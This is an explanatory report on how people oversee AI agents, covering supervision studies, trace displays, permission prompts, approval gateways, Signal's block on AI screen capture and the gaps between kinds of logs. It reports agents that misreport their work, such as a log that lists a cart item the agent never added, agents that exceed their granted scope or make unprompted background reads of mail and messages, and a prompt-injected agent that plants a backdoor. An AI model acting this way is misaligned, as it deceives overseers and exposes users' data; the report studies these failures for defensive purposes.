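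Developers tended to trust the agent when the work was unfamiliar. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same task and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement helps only if the two don't make the same mistakes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything that a fast and complex agent produces. That seems fair for an expert who can tell when a shortcut is risky. But most people would find a list of shell commands entirely unfamiliar, and trusting the agent would be the only one of these shortcuts they could use.

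Interviews cannot show how many errors the developers missed. The developers also chose small tasks. An agent that runs for six hours, as Codex did for the MacStories reviewer, leaves far more to review than a person can check at a glance.

### Is it enough to see every step?

The developers might have caught more if they had watched. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied people who did watch a graphical agent, on web pages that contained dark patterns, which are designs that steer visitors into choices against their own interest, such as a pre-ticked consent box.

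Twenty-two adults each did eight tasks on such pages alone and supervised OpenAI's agent Operator on eight others. They supervised by watching a recording that showed Operator's written plan in one panel and its actions in another. They could pause the recording. The researchers counted letting it run as approval of the agent's actions and skipping ahead as disagreement. They did not tell participants that the study was about dark patterns.

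The pages contained sixteen kinds of dark pattern. When supervising, participants avoided ten kinds more often than when they worked alone, and two kinds less often. They always avoided the remaining four either way. These are the five kinds that caught people most often when they worked alone:

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |
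| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Settings already selected for the user | 33% | 80% |
| Forced registration | 40% | 25% |
| Trick questions | 46% | 82% |

Each figure comes from about eleven people, so only the larger differences mean much. Some of the success is also due to Operator, which Tang and colleagues chose because it avoided dark patterns more often than the five other agents they tested.

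Participants avoided more manipulation when they supervised an agent than when they worked alone, but they noticed slightly less of it. In questionnaires after each task, 66% of answers reported no awareness of a dark pattern when participants had supervised, compared with 59% when they had worked alone. Supervising participants often avoided manipulation by ending the task as soon as the agent did something they hadn't expected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This protects users who don't know what the danger is, though it would also make them abandon tasks in which the agent was doing something odd but harmless.

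Participants' attention followed the agent. Several looked only at the product it had picked or the one browser tab it had opened. One participant said of the products the agent had passed over, "I did not even see other ones." Eight people described switching between the plan and the actions, and they often missed an action because the screen changed too fast. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Participants were much more careful when Operator stopped to ask them to confirm something, such as an order, and almost always examined it.

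Live supervision would probably be harder than in this study, where participants could pause the agent whenever they liked, the money and personal details were fictional, and a session lasted only about an hour. Even under these conditions, a full view of each step did not show participants everything that mattered.

### Do better displays help?

The full record of an agent's run, called a trace, contains the prompts, the model's responses, and the tool calls and their effects, in order. It soon becomes too long to read. Several groups have built displays that make a trace easier to follow, but the groups have not all tested the same thing. A display that people like, or that helps them find things quickly, may not help them catch errors.

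*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source program for people who run many agents at once. Its dashboard shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. At each desk, the user can open four views of the run. An activity feed separates the model's reasoning from its tool calls, a timeline shows how long each step took, a debugging view logs every call to the model, and a console lists only the commands and code that the agent ran. The console is probably the place to start for someone worried about what an agent did in the shell. The user can also interrupt the agent with a message or have a second model audit its work.

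Eight people tested the AgentGUI display on finished runs. They answered questions about how the agent had spent its time, which files it had produced and what it had done in the terminal. They took 90 seconds per question and got 93% right with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the agent's standard dashboard. They also reported less effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

Zhao and colleagues wrote the questions and told participants where in each display to look. So the test shows that people can look things up faster with AgentGUI when they already know what to ask. A user whose agent has read her mail overnight does not know there is anything to look up, so AgentGUI might help her less.

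In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) had sixteen developers complete three connected coding tasks, some with a live graph of the parts of their project and some with only a chat window. Chou and colleagues conclude that the graph can help developers understand the project and stay involved in oversight. Better understanding may well lead to fewer missed errors, given how much programming skill helped in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, but *Vibe-GUIDE* measured understanding rather than errors caught.

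In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) counted errors in three studies of twelve people each. They used Magentic-UI, a research interface for an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The interface shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries, screenshots and a live view of the browser. The user can edit the plan or take over the browser, and must approve irreversible actions.

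In the first study, employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once. All were familiar with agents but had not used this one. Working with the agent, they produced wrong results for one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists, and ten of twelve calculations of whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer.

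In the wrong pizza order, the log misled a careful reader. The participant had asked for garlic puffs and fries as well as the pizza. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant read and believed it, but the browser showed that the agent had added only two. A better layout would not have helped, because the text was false.

Participants complained that the text and screenshots were long and repetitive. In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore tried three kinds of summary, which they prepared by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps. Another was a written justification in which each underlined phrase led to a screenshot. The last, which they called a specification, was a checklist of what a correct answer had to satisfy, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. Participants saw a finished task and had to say whether the answer was right.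 They also ranked the displays, with 1 as the best rank:

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time per task, right and wrong answers | Mean rank for preference | Mean rank for help with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 391 s | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| Justification with screenshots | 52% | 390 s | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| Checklist and assumptions | 65% | 525 s | 2.08 | 2.25 |
| Full trace | not tested alone | not tested alone | 3.00 | 2.00 |

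People caught errors best with the checklist and also liked it most, but using it took more than two minutes per task. Each display was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People liked the full trace least but rated it the most helpful for checking. The trace was always open beside the summaries, so nobody measured how many errors people would have caught with the trace alone. People evidently don't always prefer the display they trust most for checking, and neither rating can replace a count of the errors they catch.

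The flowchart's poor result fits what participants wrote about their mistakes. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. A summary of steps encourages this mistake, because a sensible sequence can include a badly executed step. Developers who approve an agent's plan without checking its work risk the same mistake. The list of assumptions was popular because it covered things a list of actions leaves out, such as a price the agent had failed to find. But participants also felt lost when a summary told them too little about the process, and they went back to the full trace most often when they had the checklist.

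In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the checklist and compared how people found errors with and without it. Participants found errors faster with the new interface, by 0.65 standard deviations. Accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers do not consider meaningful, though with twelve participants they could easily have missed a modest real improvement. When participants missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer with the new interface than without it, by 0.85 standard deviations, which gave them less reason to check it again.

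An alert is a more forceful display because it appears whether or not the user is checking for problems. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on 303 people recruited online, about 60% of whom worked or studied outside IT. Each person completed three tasks with an agent, such as choosing a job candidate or handling email. The researchers had tampered with every agent so that it misled its user. Participants saw one of three warnings: a notice at the start, a constant reminder beside the agent's replies, or a dialogue box that interrupted them when the agent produced something suspicious.

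Afterwards, Li and colleagues asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. By this count, 8.6% of the notice group noticed something, compared with 20.0% of the reminder group and 25.0% of the interruption group. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the exact gaps are somewhat uncertain, but it is plausible that the interruption group had the highest rate. Only 2.7% of participants could say correctly what had gone wrong.

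These numbers are low for a test in which the dialogue box appeared at the right moment. A real monitor would sometimes raise false alarms, and people would get used to dismissing its warnings. In an earlier survey, people asked for real-time warnings and periodic reminders more than for any other protection, but most people who got them still noticed nothing. Some participants took a warning as a sign that the system was well made and trusted it more.

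In Li and colleagues' study, professionals with advanced coding experience were about three or four percentage points less likely than the others to notice anything under each of the three warnings. This need not contradict the experiment with Python code, where participants had to find a fault in the agent's work. In Li and colleagues' tasks, they had to suspect the agent itself, and according to the researchers, experts judged the quality of its output but trusted the way it worked. The people who noticed something had started out with less trust in AI and were more likely to have seen it fail.

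### Ordinary users and background activity

Most of these findings come from programmers or technology company employees who were judging code or answers they had asked for. Tang and colleagues' 22 volunteers and Li and colleagues' online participants come closest to ordinary users, though nine in ten of each group had a degree. None of the experiments tested whether people would notice background activity, such as a scheduled run that opened a mailbox while they were asleep.

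Interviews with a wider range of people suggest that many would not know what to look for. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), participants had trouble understanding what agents did and why, and several were confused about what "computer use" was. Participants in *PrivWeb* (2025) only partly understood what data graphical agents collect. Some assumed, without evidence, that the provider stored their data or trained models on it. Others believed that the agent could collect company files from their laptops. *PrivWeb* counts this belief as a mistake, but it would be true of an agent with permission to read those files, and the screen may not show users whether their agent has that permission.

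Software professionals may be too confident that they understand their agents. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey about permissions, 73.0% believed they fully understood how their agent behaves, but 62.6% had doubted actions it claimed to be taking.

Ordinary users may be able to notice background activity even though trained programmers miss most silent defects. Finding a defect requires understanding the code, but a user only has to remember what she asked for to recognise a request she never made. A short phone alert was enough for NewCore's employees to recognise such requests.

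Two employees of a security company are weak evidence for what other people would do. The requests they saw also stood out because nobody was using the bot at the time. During a working day, the same request might arrive among dozens that the user had caused herself, and she would have to remember which ones were hers.

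## Do permission requests give a person control?

Many agents ask for permission before they act, because a user who learns of an action afterwards may be too late to prevent harm. When an agent asks first, she can still refuse, and she doesn't have to search a record to find out about the action. How much control this gives her depends on what information the request includes and how many other requests she has already answered that day.

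### Three moments of consent

A user can give consent when she installs an agent, just before it acts, or through a standing rule that approves or refuses a class of actions.

The permission a user grants at installation is usually the broadest. The operating system asks once whether a program may use accessibility features, read notifications or open every file on the disk. The request shows the program's name and the kind of access, but not which applications the program will read or when. In Reuters' test on a Mac, such permissions let Muse read Signal, even though nobody had connected Signal to it.

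Full Disk Access, the Mac permission in Jason Aten's case, covers even more. Apple offers it for programs such as backup services. Patrick Wardle, a Mac security specialist, points out in TecnoAndroid's *macOS, Apple cambia l’Accesso completo al disco dopo il caso Muse* that a program with this permission can read every file that does not belong to the root user, including browsing history, cookies and chats.

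Wardle was responding to Meta's account of how Muse reads messages. The Straits Times' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data* quotes Meta spokesperson Andy Stone as saying that a user has to enable both Full Disk Access and a separate Messages connector. When reporters asked what would stop Muse from reading the messages with Full Disk Access alone, as any other program could, Meta's press office repeated its earlier statement. macOS enforces the Full Disk Access setting, but the connector is a switch inside Muse, so the user has to rely on Meta to respect it.

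A request before each action is much more specific. It shows a particular command, file or service, and it often arrives while the user still remembers what she asked for. But she may misjudge what the command will do. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* approved an action with one result in mind and got another. A request also covers only one step. The executive whose banking details ended up in Slack might have approved separate requests to look at his account and to message his colleagues, without realising that the message would include what the agent had found in the account.

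With a standing rule, the user decides about actions in advance. She might let an agent read anything in one folder but forbid it to delete files anywhere. Such a rule applies even when she isn't paying attention, but she has to foresee the cases it should cover, and she may hear nothing more about the actions it approves. Users can also create rules almost by accident. Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI, another coding agent, let a user approve a request once or extend the approval to the whole session or longer, so a user who only means to clear one prompt can end up approving many later requests.

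People may write poor rules even when they take the time. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes an experiment in which Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions. Yan compared approval of each action, automatic review by a model, and rules that the participants wrote themselves. The participants' rules stopped less overreach than either alternative. When they could decide in advance, people mostly chose "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act. Most of the overreaching actions went ahead with a person's explicit approval.

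### How developers answer requests

*Let the Agent Do It?* reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and a survey of 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, LinkedIn, Reddit and similar channels, and about 70% of the people surveyed had worked in IT for at least six years. All the figures are self-reported.

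In the survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. Some look at only one part of a request, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). Yet elsewhere in the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions. Some of them may have meant that they care about permissions in general, or that they read closely when something looks risky. Given this gap, even the 47.7% figure may be too high.

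People decide largely by the kind of access and whether it fits the task:

| Kind of request | Respondents' answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Access in a controlled or isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Access with clear bounds | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| An action that does not fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
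| Sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Administrator (root) access | Would never grant | 56.1% |

These rules are sensible for protecting a computer from damage. They are less suited to protecting privacy, because almost everyone is less cautious when an agent only asks to read, and all of Grok Bot's unprompted requests were requests to read. Many respondents would still be cautious about email and personal information, but that is hard to keep up with an assistant whose main purpose is to handle email. A developer asking an agent to fix code needs that caution less than a user of Muse does.

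After granting permission, 40.2% of respondents let the agent run with what the researchers call "little active monitoring", and 26.2% watch which files it reads. Respondents could choose several answers, and 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, so at least ten of those who reported little monitoring must also intervene at times. They probably supervise some tasks and leave others alone. The 26.2% figure may partly reflect what the tools display, since 45.8% wanted a clearer view of what the agent had accessed.

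Refusing a request can also achieve less than the user expects. A developer debugging with Codex refused several requests. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and he could not tell whether its new approach respected the limits he had tried to set. Users often want an agent to look for another way after a refusal, such as a solution that needs no private data. But a user who refuses to let an agent open a file of passwords may not want it to use her passwords at all. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that developers let users choose between refusing a single action and ruling out the whole approach.

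Similarly, an approval can cover more than the task requires. Another interviewee gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. Its permission allowed those changes.

### What the approval rate means

People tend to read requests less carefully as they see more of them, an effect called approval fatigue when the requests come from agents. A third of the survey's respondents said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee stopped caring because the requests all looked alike, and another objected to having to click something every ten seconds. Studies of browser warnings found the same effect long before agents existed.

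Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's own data. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites this figure as evidence of fatigue. OpenAI and GitHub do not appear to have published comparable rates.

The 93% approval rate is weaker evidence of fatigue than it seems. Most of a coding agent's requests are harmless, so a perfectly attentive user would also approve nearly everything. Suppose 5 requests in 1,000 are harmful. A user who approves 93% of the 1,000 refuses 70. Those 70 could include all five harmful requests or none, and the approval rate would be the same. To measure control, a developer would have to plant harmful requests among ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones users refuse.

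The high approval rate shows that most interruptions changed nothing, and developers have looked for ways to reduce them. Anthropic introduced Auto Mode in Claude Code partly to reduce approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* summarises a comparison of five commercial agents by Michael and Roesner, who found that users often had to choose between burdensome manual approval and permission decisions made by a language model. A model doesn't get tired of reading requests, but it can misjudge them. Michael and Roesner also found that the commercial systems gave users limited insight and control.

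OpenAI uses a sandbox, a restricted environment on the computer, to limit where Codex can act. Agents can work freely inside a sandbox but need further approval to act outside it. Three of the interviewees paid less attention to permission requests when they worked in a controlled environment. This is reasonable as long as the environment contains nothing they would mind losing or disclosing.

Some researchers have tried to predict what a user would allow from what she allowed before. Wu and colleagues, for example, combined a user's earlier decisions with information about the situation. This could spare her many prompts, but it relies on her having thought about those earlier decisions. If she approved the last fifty requests because she was in a hurry, software that learns from them will keep approving requests for her when she is no longer in a hurry.

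### How small error rates add up

A simple calculation shows why the number of requests matters. The figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose a person wrongly approves a harmful request with probability p, and that her mistakes are independent of one another. If she receives n harmful requests, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a user misses 20% of harmful requests (p) and receives 10 of them (n), the chance that she approves at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

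Showing her fewer prompts helps only if something else deals with the harmful requests she no longer sees. A sandbox might make eight of the ten impossible, because the files or accounts are out of the agent's reach. She might then read the remaining two more carefully and wrongly approve only 5%. The table compares several arrangements, each with ten harmful requests in total:

| What happens to the ten harmful requests | Chance that at least one gets through |
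|---|---|
| She judges all ten and wrongly approves 20% | 89% |
| She judges all ten and wrongly approves 5% | 40% |
| A sandbox stops eight; she judges two and wrongly approves 20% | 36% |
| A sandbox stops eight; she judges two and wrongly approves 5% | 10% |
| A model judges eight and misses 10%; she judges two and wrongly approves 5% | 61% |
| A standing rule approves eight; she judges two | 100% |

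The last three rows look identical to the user, who sees two harmful requests in each. So an agent that prompts her less often could be much safer than before or much more dangerous, and she can't tell which from the number of prompts. In the fifth row, the model's error rate is half the 20% she started with, but most of the risk now comes from the model because it handles most of the requests.

Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because someone who clicks through one prompt at the end of a long day will probably click through the next. If a person approved everything on one day in five and made no mistakes on the others, her average error rate would still be 20%. If all ten harmful requests came on the same day, the chance of at least one getting through would fall from 89% to 20%, but all ten would get through if she was approving everything that day. The average number getting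 through would be two in both cases. The formula's 89% is therefore not a forecast, since it assumes independent mistakes. The number of requests isn't fixed either, because an agent that looks for a way around each refusal may make more requests.

In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that a prompt should also show whether and how the user can undo the action, with stronger warnings when she can't. This would help with deleted files and non-refundable bookings. Reading is harder to classify this way, because an agent can read a mailbox without changing anything in it, yet nobody can undo the disclosure.

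### Approval outside the agent

All these prompts come from the agent's own software, so a user gets one only if the developer decided that an action needed it. Grok Bot's background check-ins ran without any prompt. NewCore's gateway still sent the employees approval requests, because it did not depend on the bot or xAI to trigger them.

A gateway keeps account credentials away from the agent. A program usually reaches a mailbox or calendar with an OAuth token, a credential that the service issues so that the program can act for the user. With a gateway, the agent has no lasting token of its own and sends its request to the gateway, which records it and checks it against the organisation's policy. If the policy requires a person's approval, the gateway drops the request unless the account's owner approves it on her phone within three minutes. In NewCore's second test, each approval covered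 a single call, so the colleague's consent to one read in the afternoon could not be used for another the next morning.

Because silence counts as refusal, a person keeps control even while she is asleep, and the bots' night-time requests failed for this reason. The same rule blocks overnight work she would have wanted. She could write a standing rule to allow it, but then she would no longer be asked. Three minutes is also a short time to respond for someone who is driving or in a meeting. NewCore recommends that security teams review the requests the gateway escalated as well as the approvals. Users of a gateway can also develop approval fatigue. NewCore's employees could manage the few unprompted requests they received each day, but a busy agent might produce dozens in a morning.

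A gateway controls only the requests that pass through it. When an agent opens a file on the user's disk, runs a shell command or reads a window through the accessibility service, it sends no request to a connected account, so the gateway cannot hold the action. In Reuters' tests, Muse read Signal messages through local routes like these, so a gateway of this kind would not have stopped it. An agent can also reach an account without the gateway if it has its own token or works in a browser where the user is already signed in. For this reason, NewCore, which sells such gateways, advises companies to route credentials through one instead of giving agents tokens directly.

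The gateway can hold some requests for the user's approval, such as a request to read the calendar. But if the user approves, the gateway can't control what the agent's provider does with the calendar data afterwards.

### Applications that refuse agents

Local routes need a control on the device itself. Signal tried to provide one in its own app, without waiting for users to work out which permissions they had granted. *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* (Whittaker, 2026) announced on 20 November 2026 that the app would block assistants built into phones, such as Apple's Siri AI and Google's Gemini, from capturing its screen.

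Signal blocks AI assistants differently on iPhones and Android phones. On iOS 27, a setting called "Block Siri AI" blocks all screenshots inside the app by default. On supported Android phones, Signal turns on its older "Screen security" setting when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. According to Help Net Security's *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* (2026), Signal chose detection because many Android manufacturers provide no reliable way to notice screenshot attempts once an app has disabled screenshots. The outlet's reporter tried to take a screenshot and got Signal's logo on a white background.

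Signal's protection also stops users from taking their own screenshots. They can turn it off, and TechRadar's *Signal can now block AI agents out of your private chats* adds that iPhone users can pause it for ten minutes. The year before, Signal had used a similar block on Windows 11 against Recall, a Microsoft feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds and makes the contents searchable. Signal marked its window with the flag that film services use to prevent copying. Such blocks can be a bigger problem for people with disabilities. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025) acknowledges that some screen readers and magnifiers may not work properly with the Windows protection on. It is difficult to block an agent that reads the screen without also blocking a person's reading aid, because both may use the same functions.

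Signal admits that its protection is incomplete, since an agent might still find messages in files on the device. Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents* adds that agents can still read notifications, and that the screenshot block on one person's phone does nothing if the other person in the conversation has turned it off.

Signal has no such protection on the Mac. "We cannot reliably block screenshots on macOS," Whittaker wrote. According to TechRadar, Signal says that the Mac's safeguards against continuous screen recording do not apply to single screenshots, and that Apple's replacements for its older tools work only for copy-protected media such as streamed films. Signal advises people with macOS 27 to add the app to the "Excluded Apps" list in Siri's settings. That list restricts Siri, but a user who has given Muse screenshot and accessibility permissions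 would still have to revoke them.

Signal's new measures therefore don't close either of the routes Muse used to obtain messages in Reuters' tests: notifications on Android, and accessibility access with screenshots on the Mac. Signal aimed the measures mainly at the phones' built-in assistants. The user never installed these assistants, and so never had to grant them any permissions at setup.

Apple's change to accessibility access on the Mac, which IBTimes UK dates to the macOS 27.3 test version of 16 November, could in principle let users allow this access without also allowing broader control of the device. But if someone set up Muse in September, the broad permission stays in place unless she withdraws it.

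Apple had also promised in October to make Full Disk Access harder to grant by mistake. In a post quoted by The National's *Apple to tighten Mac privacy controls against AI agents* (2026), it conceded that this permission "largely sidesteps" the Mac's other privacy controls and said users would have to take "very explicit" action to grant it. KBY Technologies' *Signal Blocks OS AI Agents; macOS 27.3 Full Disk Access Changes* reports that the macOS 27.3 test version adds such obstacles. They may prevent accidental grants, but a user who deliberately grants the permission still opens her files, mail, messages and browsing history with a single approval. She would need to understand what an agent might do with all of it.

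Apple also said in its post that Full Disk Access can compromise the privacy of the people a user communicates with. Clearer permission requests don't solve this, because only the device's owner decides whether an agent can read a conversation, even though someone else may have written half the messages. Aten's podcast co-host, for example, had no say in whether Muse could read their exchange.

This is a good argument for Signal's main demand, that operating systems give developers a simple, documented way to keep AI out of their applications. Whittaker wants it to cover screen reading, files, notifications and programming interfaces, without making the application less useful. She also wants better documentation of how built-in agents handle data, because Signal's developers had to spend months investigating this themselves. For agents from other companies, such as Muse, she wants tools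 that stop them from using accessibility access as "a skeleton key".

If applications could refuse agents, a user would no longer have to predict the consequences of each broad permission. But she might want an agent to read her messages, perhaps because she can't easily read them herself, and the application's developer could overrule her. A company could also use this power to block competing assistants. One compromise would be to follow Signal's settings, with the protection on by default and a warning for anyone who turns it off. The user would keep control, but the other people in her conversations would lose some protection if she turned it off.

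Apple, Google and Microsoft have said little in public about the demand. They did not immediately respond to Starks (2026) for *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to ‘existential threat’*. Whittaker wrote that Google and Apple were discussing the matter with Signal and that she was "cautiously optimistic". According to El Destape, Google also said it was considering giving users more control. More control would help users, but they would still have to work out what each permission lets an agent read, a task that Signal wants applications to be able to take over.

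## What does each kind of log record, and what does it miss?

A permission request shows a user what an agent proposes to do. The user needs a log to see what the agent actually did, including anything it did without asking permission. Several programs may have kept logs, each covering a different part of the agent's work.

In this harmless example, a user asks an agent on her computer to tidy her Downloads folder, which holds 312 files. The agent writes and runs a script that moves 300 files into subfolders, deletes 12 that look like duplicates, and sets up an hourly job that copies the folder to her cloud drive. She didn't ask for the copies, though she may be glad to have them. The log entries below are invented and simplified.

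### The chat and the agent's summary

The user will probably look first at the chat, where the model has written, "I sorted your Downloads folder by file type, removed some duplicates and set up a backup." This is true, but she can't tell from it which 12 files are gone, or that the backup sends her files to another company's servers every hour. The model wrote the summary from its script and the script's output. If the script printed only "done", the model doesn't have the 12 names either, and its answer may be a guess if she asks for them.

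Some agents save much more to disk than they show in the chat. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines. They installed it on a virtual Linux computer, copied the disk before and after each action, and compared the copies to see which files had changed. Most of OpenClaw's data was in a hidden folder in the user's home directory. The transcripts there contained the conversation, the model's reasoning and the tool calls, so they would probably include the text of the tidying script.

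OpenClaw also has its own scheduler, which keeps a list of jobs and a log of each run. If the agent had used it for the hourly copy, the user could look up every run. The script in the example instead handed the job to the operating system, which runs it without OpenClaw, so the transcript would show how the job began but not what it did afterwards.

A user can open such a folder only if the agent runs on her machine. *FALC* (2026), a model for forensic work on AI systems, notes that an AI system's traces may be on the user's device, on the provider's server, or on both. With a cloud agent such as Grok Bot, the user can see only what the provider shows her.

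### The application trace

An application trace comes from the software around the model. Developers use products such as LangSmith and Langfuse to collect traces and read them. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes conventions that give the entries common names, so that different products can read the same trace. Each entry, called a span, covers one timed operation. For the Downloads job, a trace might look like this:

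```
invoke_agent  home-assistant               14:02:05   41 s
   chat  (model)                           14:02:05    6 s
   execute_tool  run_script   call_07      14:02:11   29 s   ok
   chat  (model)                           14:02:40    6 s
```

The log records that the model was asked what to do, the script ran for 29 seconds without an error, and the model wrote its summary. A developer can use this to see why the agent was slow, but the user learns only that a script ran.

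The trace contains so little because OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tells developers not to record instructions, inputs or outputs unless somebody opts in, since they are often large and private. If somebody did opt in, the trace would include the user's request, the full script and anything the script printed. A programmer could then work out how the script identified duplicates, but she still might not learn which files it selected, because that depended on what was in the folder at 14:02.

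The trace would also miss the hourly copies. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious version of this case, in which an agent sets up an hourly job that connects to an attacker's computer. LangSmith or Langfuse can record the conversation and the creation of the job. But when the job runs an hour later, the operating system starts it outside the agent's software, possibly after the agent has stopped running, so the trace gets no new entry.

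Logs can also miss the effects of failed attempts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that every record of a tool call include a summary of side effects, because a record marked only "failed" omits the files and processes left for the next attempt. Suppose the first script had crashed after moving 120 files and a second one had finished the job. A trace that showed one failure and one success would suggest that the second script made all the changes.

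### The operating system's record

Programs have to go through the operating system's core, the kernel, to change a file or start another program. A recorder at that level can therefore log a script's actions without any help from the agent. For the Downloads job, its entries might read:

```
14:02:12  anna  python3 (4127)  rename  Downloads/invoice.pdf -> Downloads/PDFs/invoice.pdf
14:02:31  anna  python3 (4127)  delete  Downloads/invoice (1).pdf
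14:02:39  anna  crontab (4135)  write   scheduled jobs for anna
15:00:01  anna  python3 (5210)  start   copy_downloads.py, started by cron
```

The log would contain 300 lines like the first and 12 like the second. It is the only record in the example that names every deleted file, and it also shows each run of the hourly job. It doesn't contain the user's request, and the second column shows her name because the agent runs under her account. *Personal Systems* points out that computers log the actions of most coding agents as the user's own, a problem that separate accounts can solve.

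The tools for making such a record differ in what they pick up:

- Linux has a built-in audit system, which writes an entry for each event that matches a rule an administrator has set. Falco and Tracee are free monitors for Linux. Falco raises alerts for events that match its rules, and these mostly describe signs of an attack, so it would probably produce nothing for 300 renamed files.
- Windows keeps event logs and can audit access to chosen folders. Microsoft's Sysmon records more about processes, network connections and files. It has event types for creating and deleting a file but none for renaming one, and moving a file within a disk is a rename, so the 300 moves might be missing.
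- Apple's Endpoint Security is an interface through which approved programs receive events such as file renames and deletions as they happen. It doesn't store a log itself. A security product has to be running and saving the events.

Some recorders also miss events they are meant to record. In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) tested a portable recorder that checks at intervals which processes are running. It missed processes that started and ended between two checks, so it could miss the command that schedules a job, which can finish in a few milliseconds. It also slowed three test workloads by 62% to 409%. A recorder that receives each event from the kernel slows work much less. Bao and colleagues' recorder, which does this on Linux, slowed three tasks by at most 8%.

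### Gateway, network and cloud logs

The hourly copies leave the computer, so other machines may have a record of them. A log on the home router or a company firewall would show roughly this:

```
15:00:04  Anna's laptop -> drive.example.com   1.9 GB sent
```

The connection is encrypted, so the network log has no file names, but the time and size it records are still useful. Many people would look further if they saw a 1.9-gigabyte upload at three in the morning from a laptop nobody was using.

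A gateway like NewCore's can record much more, including the contents of each request. It is also the only place in this example where a log of approvals arises naturally. But it can log only the actions it can control, so it would have no entry for the moves and deletions on the disk, or for the uploads if the script used a cloud-drive program that was already signed in.

Some gateways sit between the agent and its language model. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, explains that these gateways can log which model was used, the response time and the amount of text processed, but not what the agent does with local tools. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells gateways and so has little reason to understate what they record.

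The cloud service has the last record:

```
15:00:09  anna@example.com  upload  Downloads/PDFs/invoice.pdf   app: Drive Sync
```

The drive's log lists each file that arrived, with the time, the account and the program. It doesn't show the 12 deleted files, because the script removed them before the first copy. It also doesn't show that an agent was involved, unless the agent has its own login or connection to the drive. The user might assume the files came from a backup she had turned on months ago and forgotten.

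| Record | What it captures of the Downloads job | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and summary | The request, and the agent's description of the result | Names of the deleted files; the hourly runs |
| Application trace, default settings | One successful script call, with its time and length | The request, the script, the files, the hourly runs |
| Application trace with content | Also the request, the script and its printed output | Any file operation the script did not print; the hourly runs |
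| Operating system's event record | Each move and deletion, the new job, every run | The request and the reason |
| Network log | Time, destination and size of each upload | File names; everything done on the disk |
| Gateway log | Each request through the gateway, and who approved it | Local file operations; uploads by another route |
| Cloud service's log | Each uploaded file, with time, account and program | The deleted files; the agent; the reason |

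The system row assumes a recorder that logs every file operation, which few home computers have.

### The semantic gap

The application trace shows one successful "run script" call. The system record shows 312 file operations and a new scheduled job, but not the reason for any of them. Researchers call the difference between a record of what was asked and a record of what the computer did the semantic gap. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that reads a malicious web page while improving some code, then plants a backdoor. An application monitor might show a successful script call, and a system monitor might show a shell process writing to a file. Both entries look normal, and neither shows that the agent had stopped doing what its user wanted.

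More detail in one kind of log doesn't make up for what that log leaves out. Suppose the hourly job copies all 300 remaining files every time. After a day it has run 24 times, and the system record has 7,200 entries for file reads, but none of them contains the instruction that led to the reads.

Someone reading a system log can't always tell a harmless action from a harmful one without the instruction that led to it. If a hidden job uploads a private folder every hour, a backup the user requested looks the same in the log as data theft. Bao and colleagues similarly point out that adding a scheduled job on Linux is benign or malicious only in relation to the request behind it. A security program that checked only system events would either flag the user's backup or ignore all jobs of this kind, including those that steal data.

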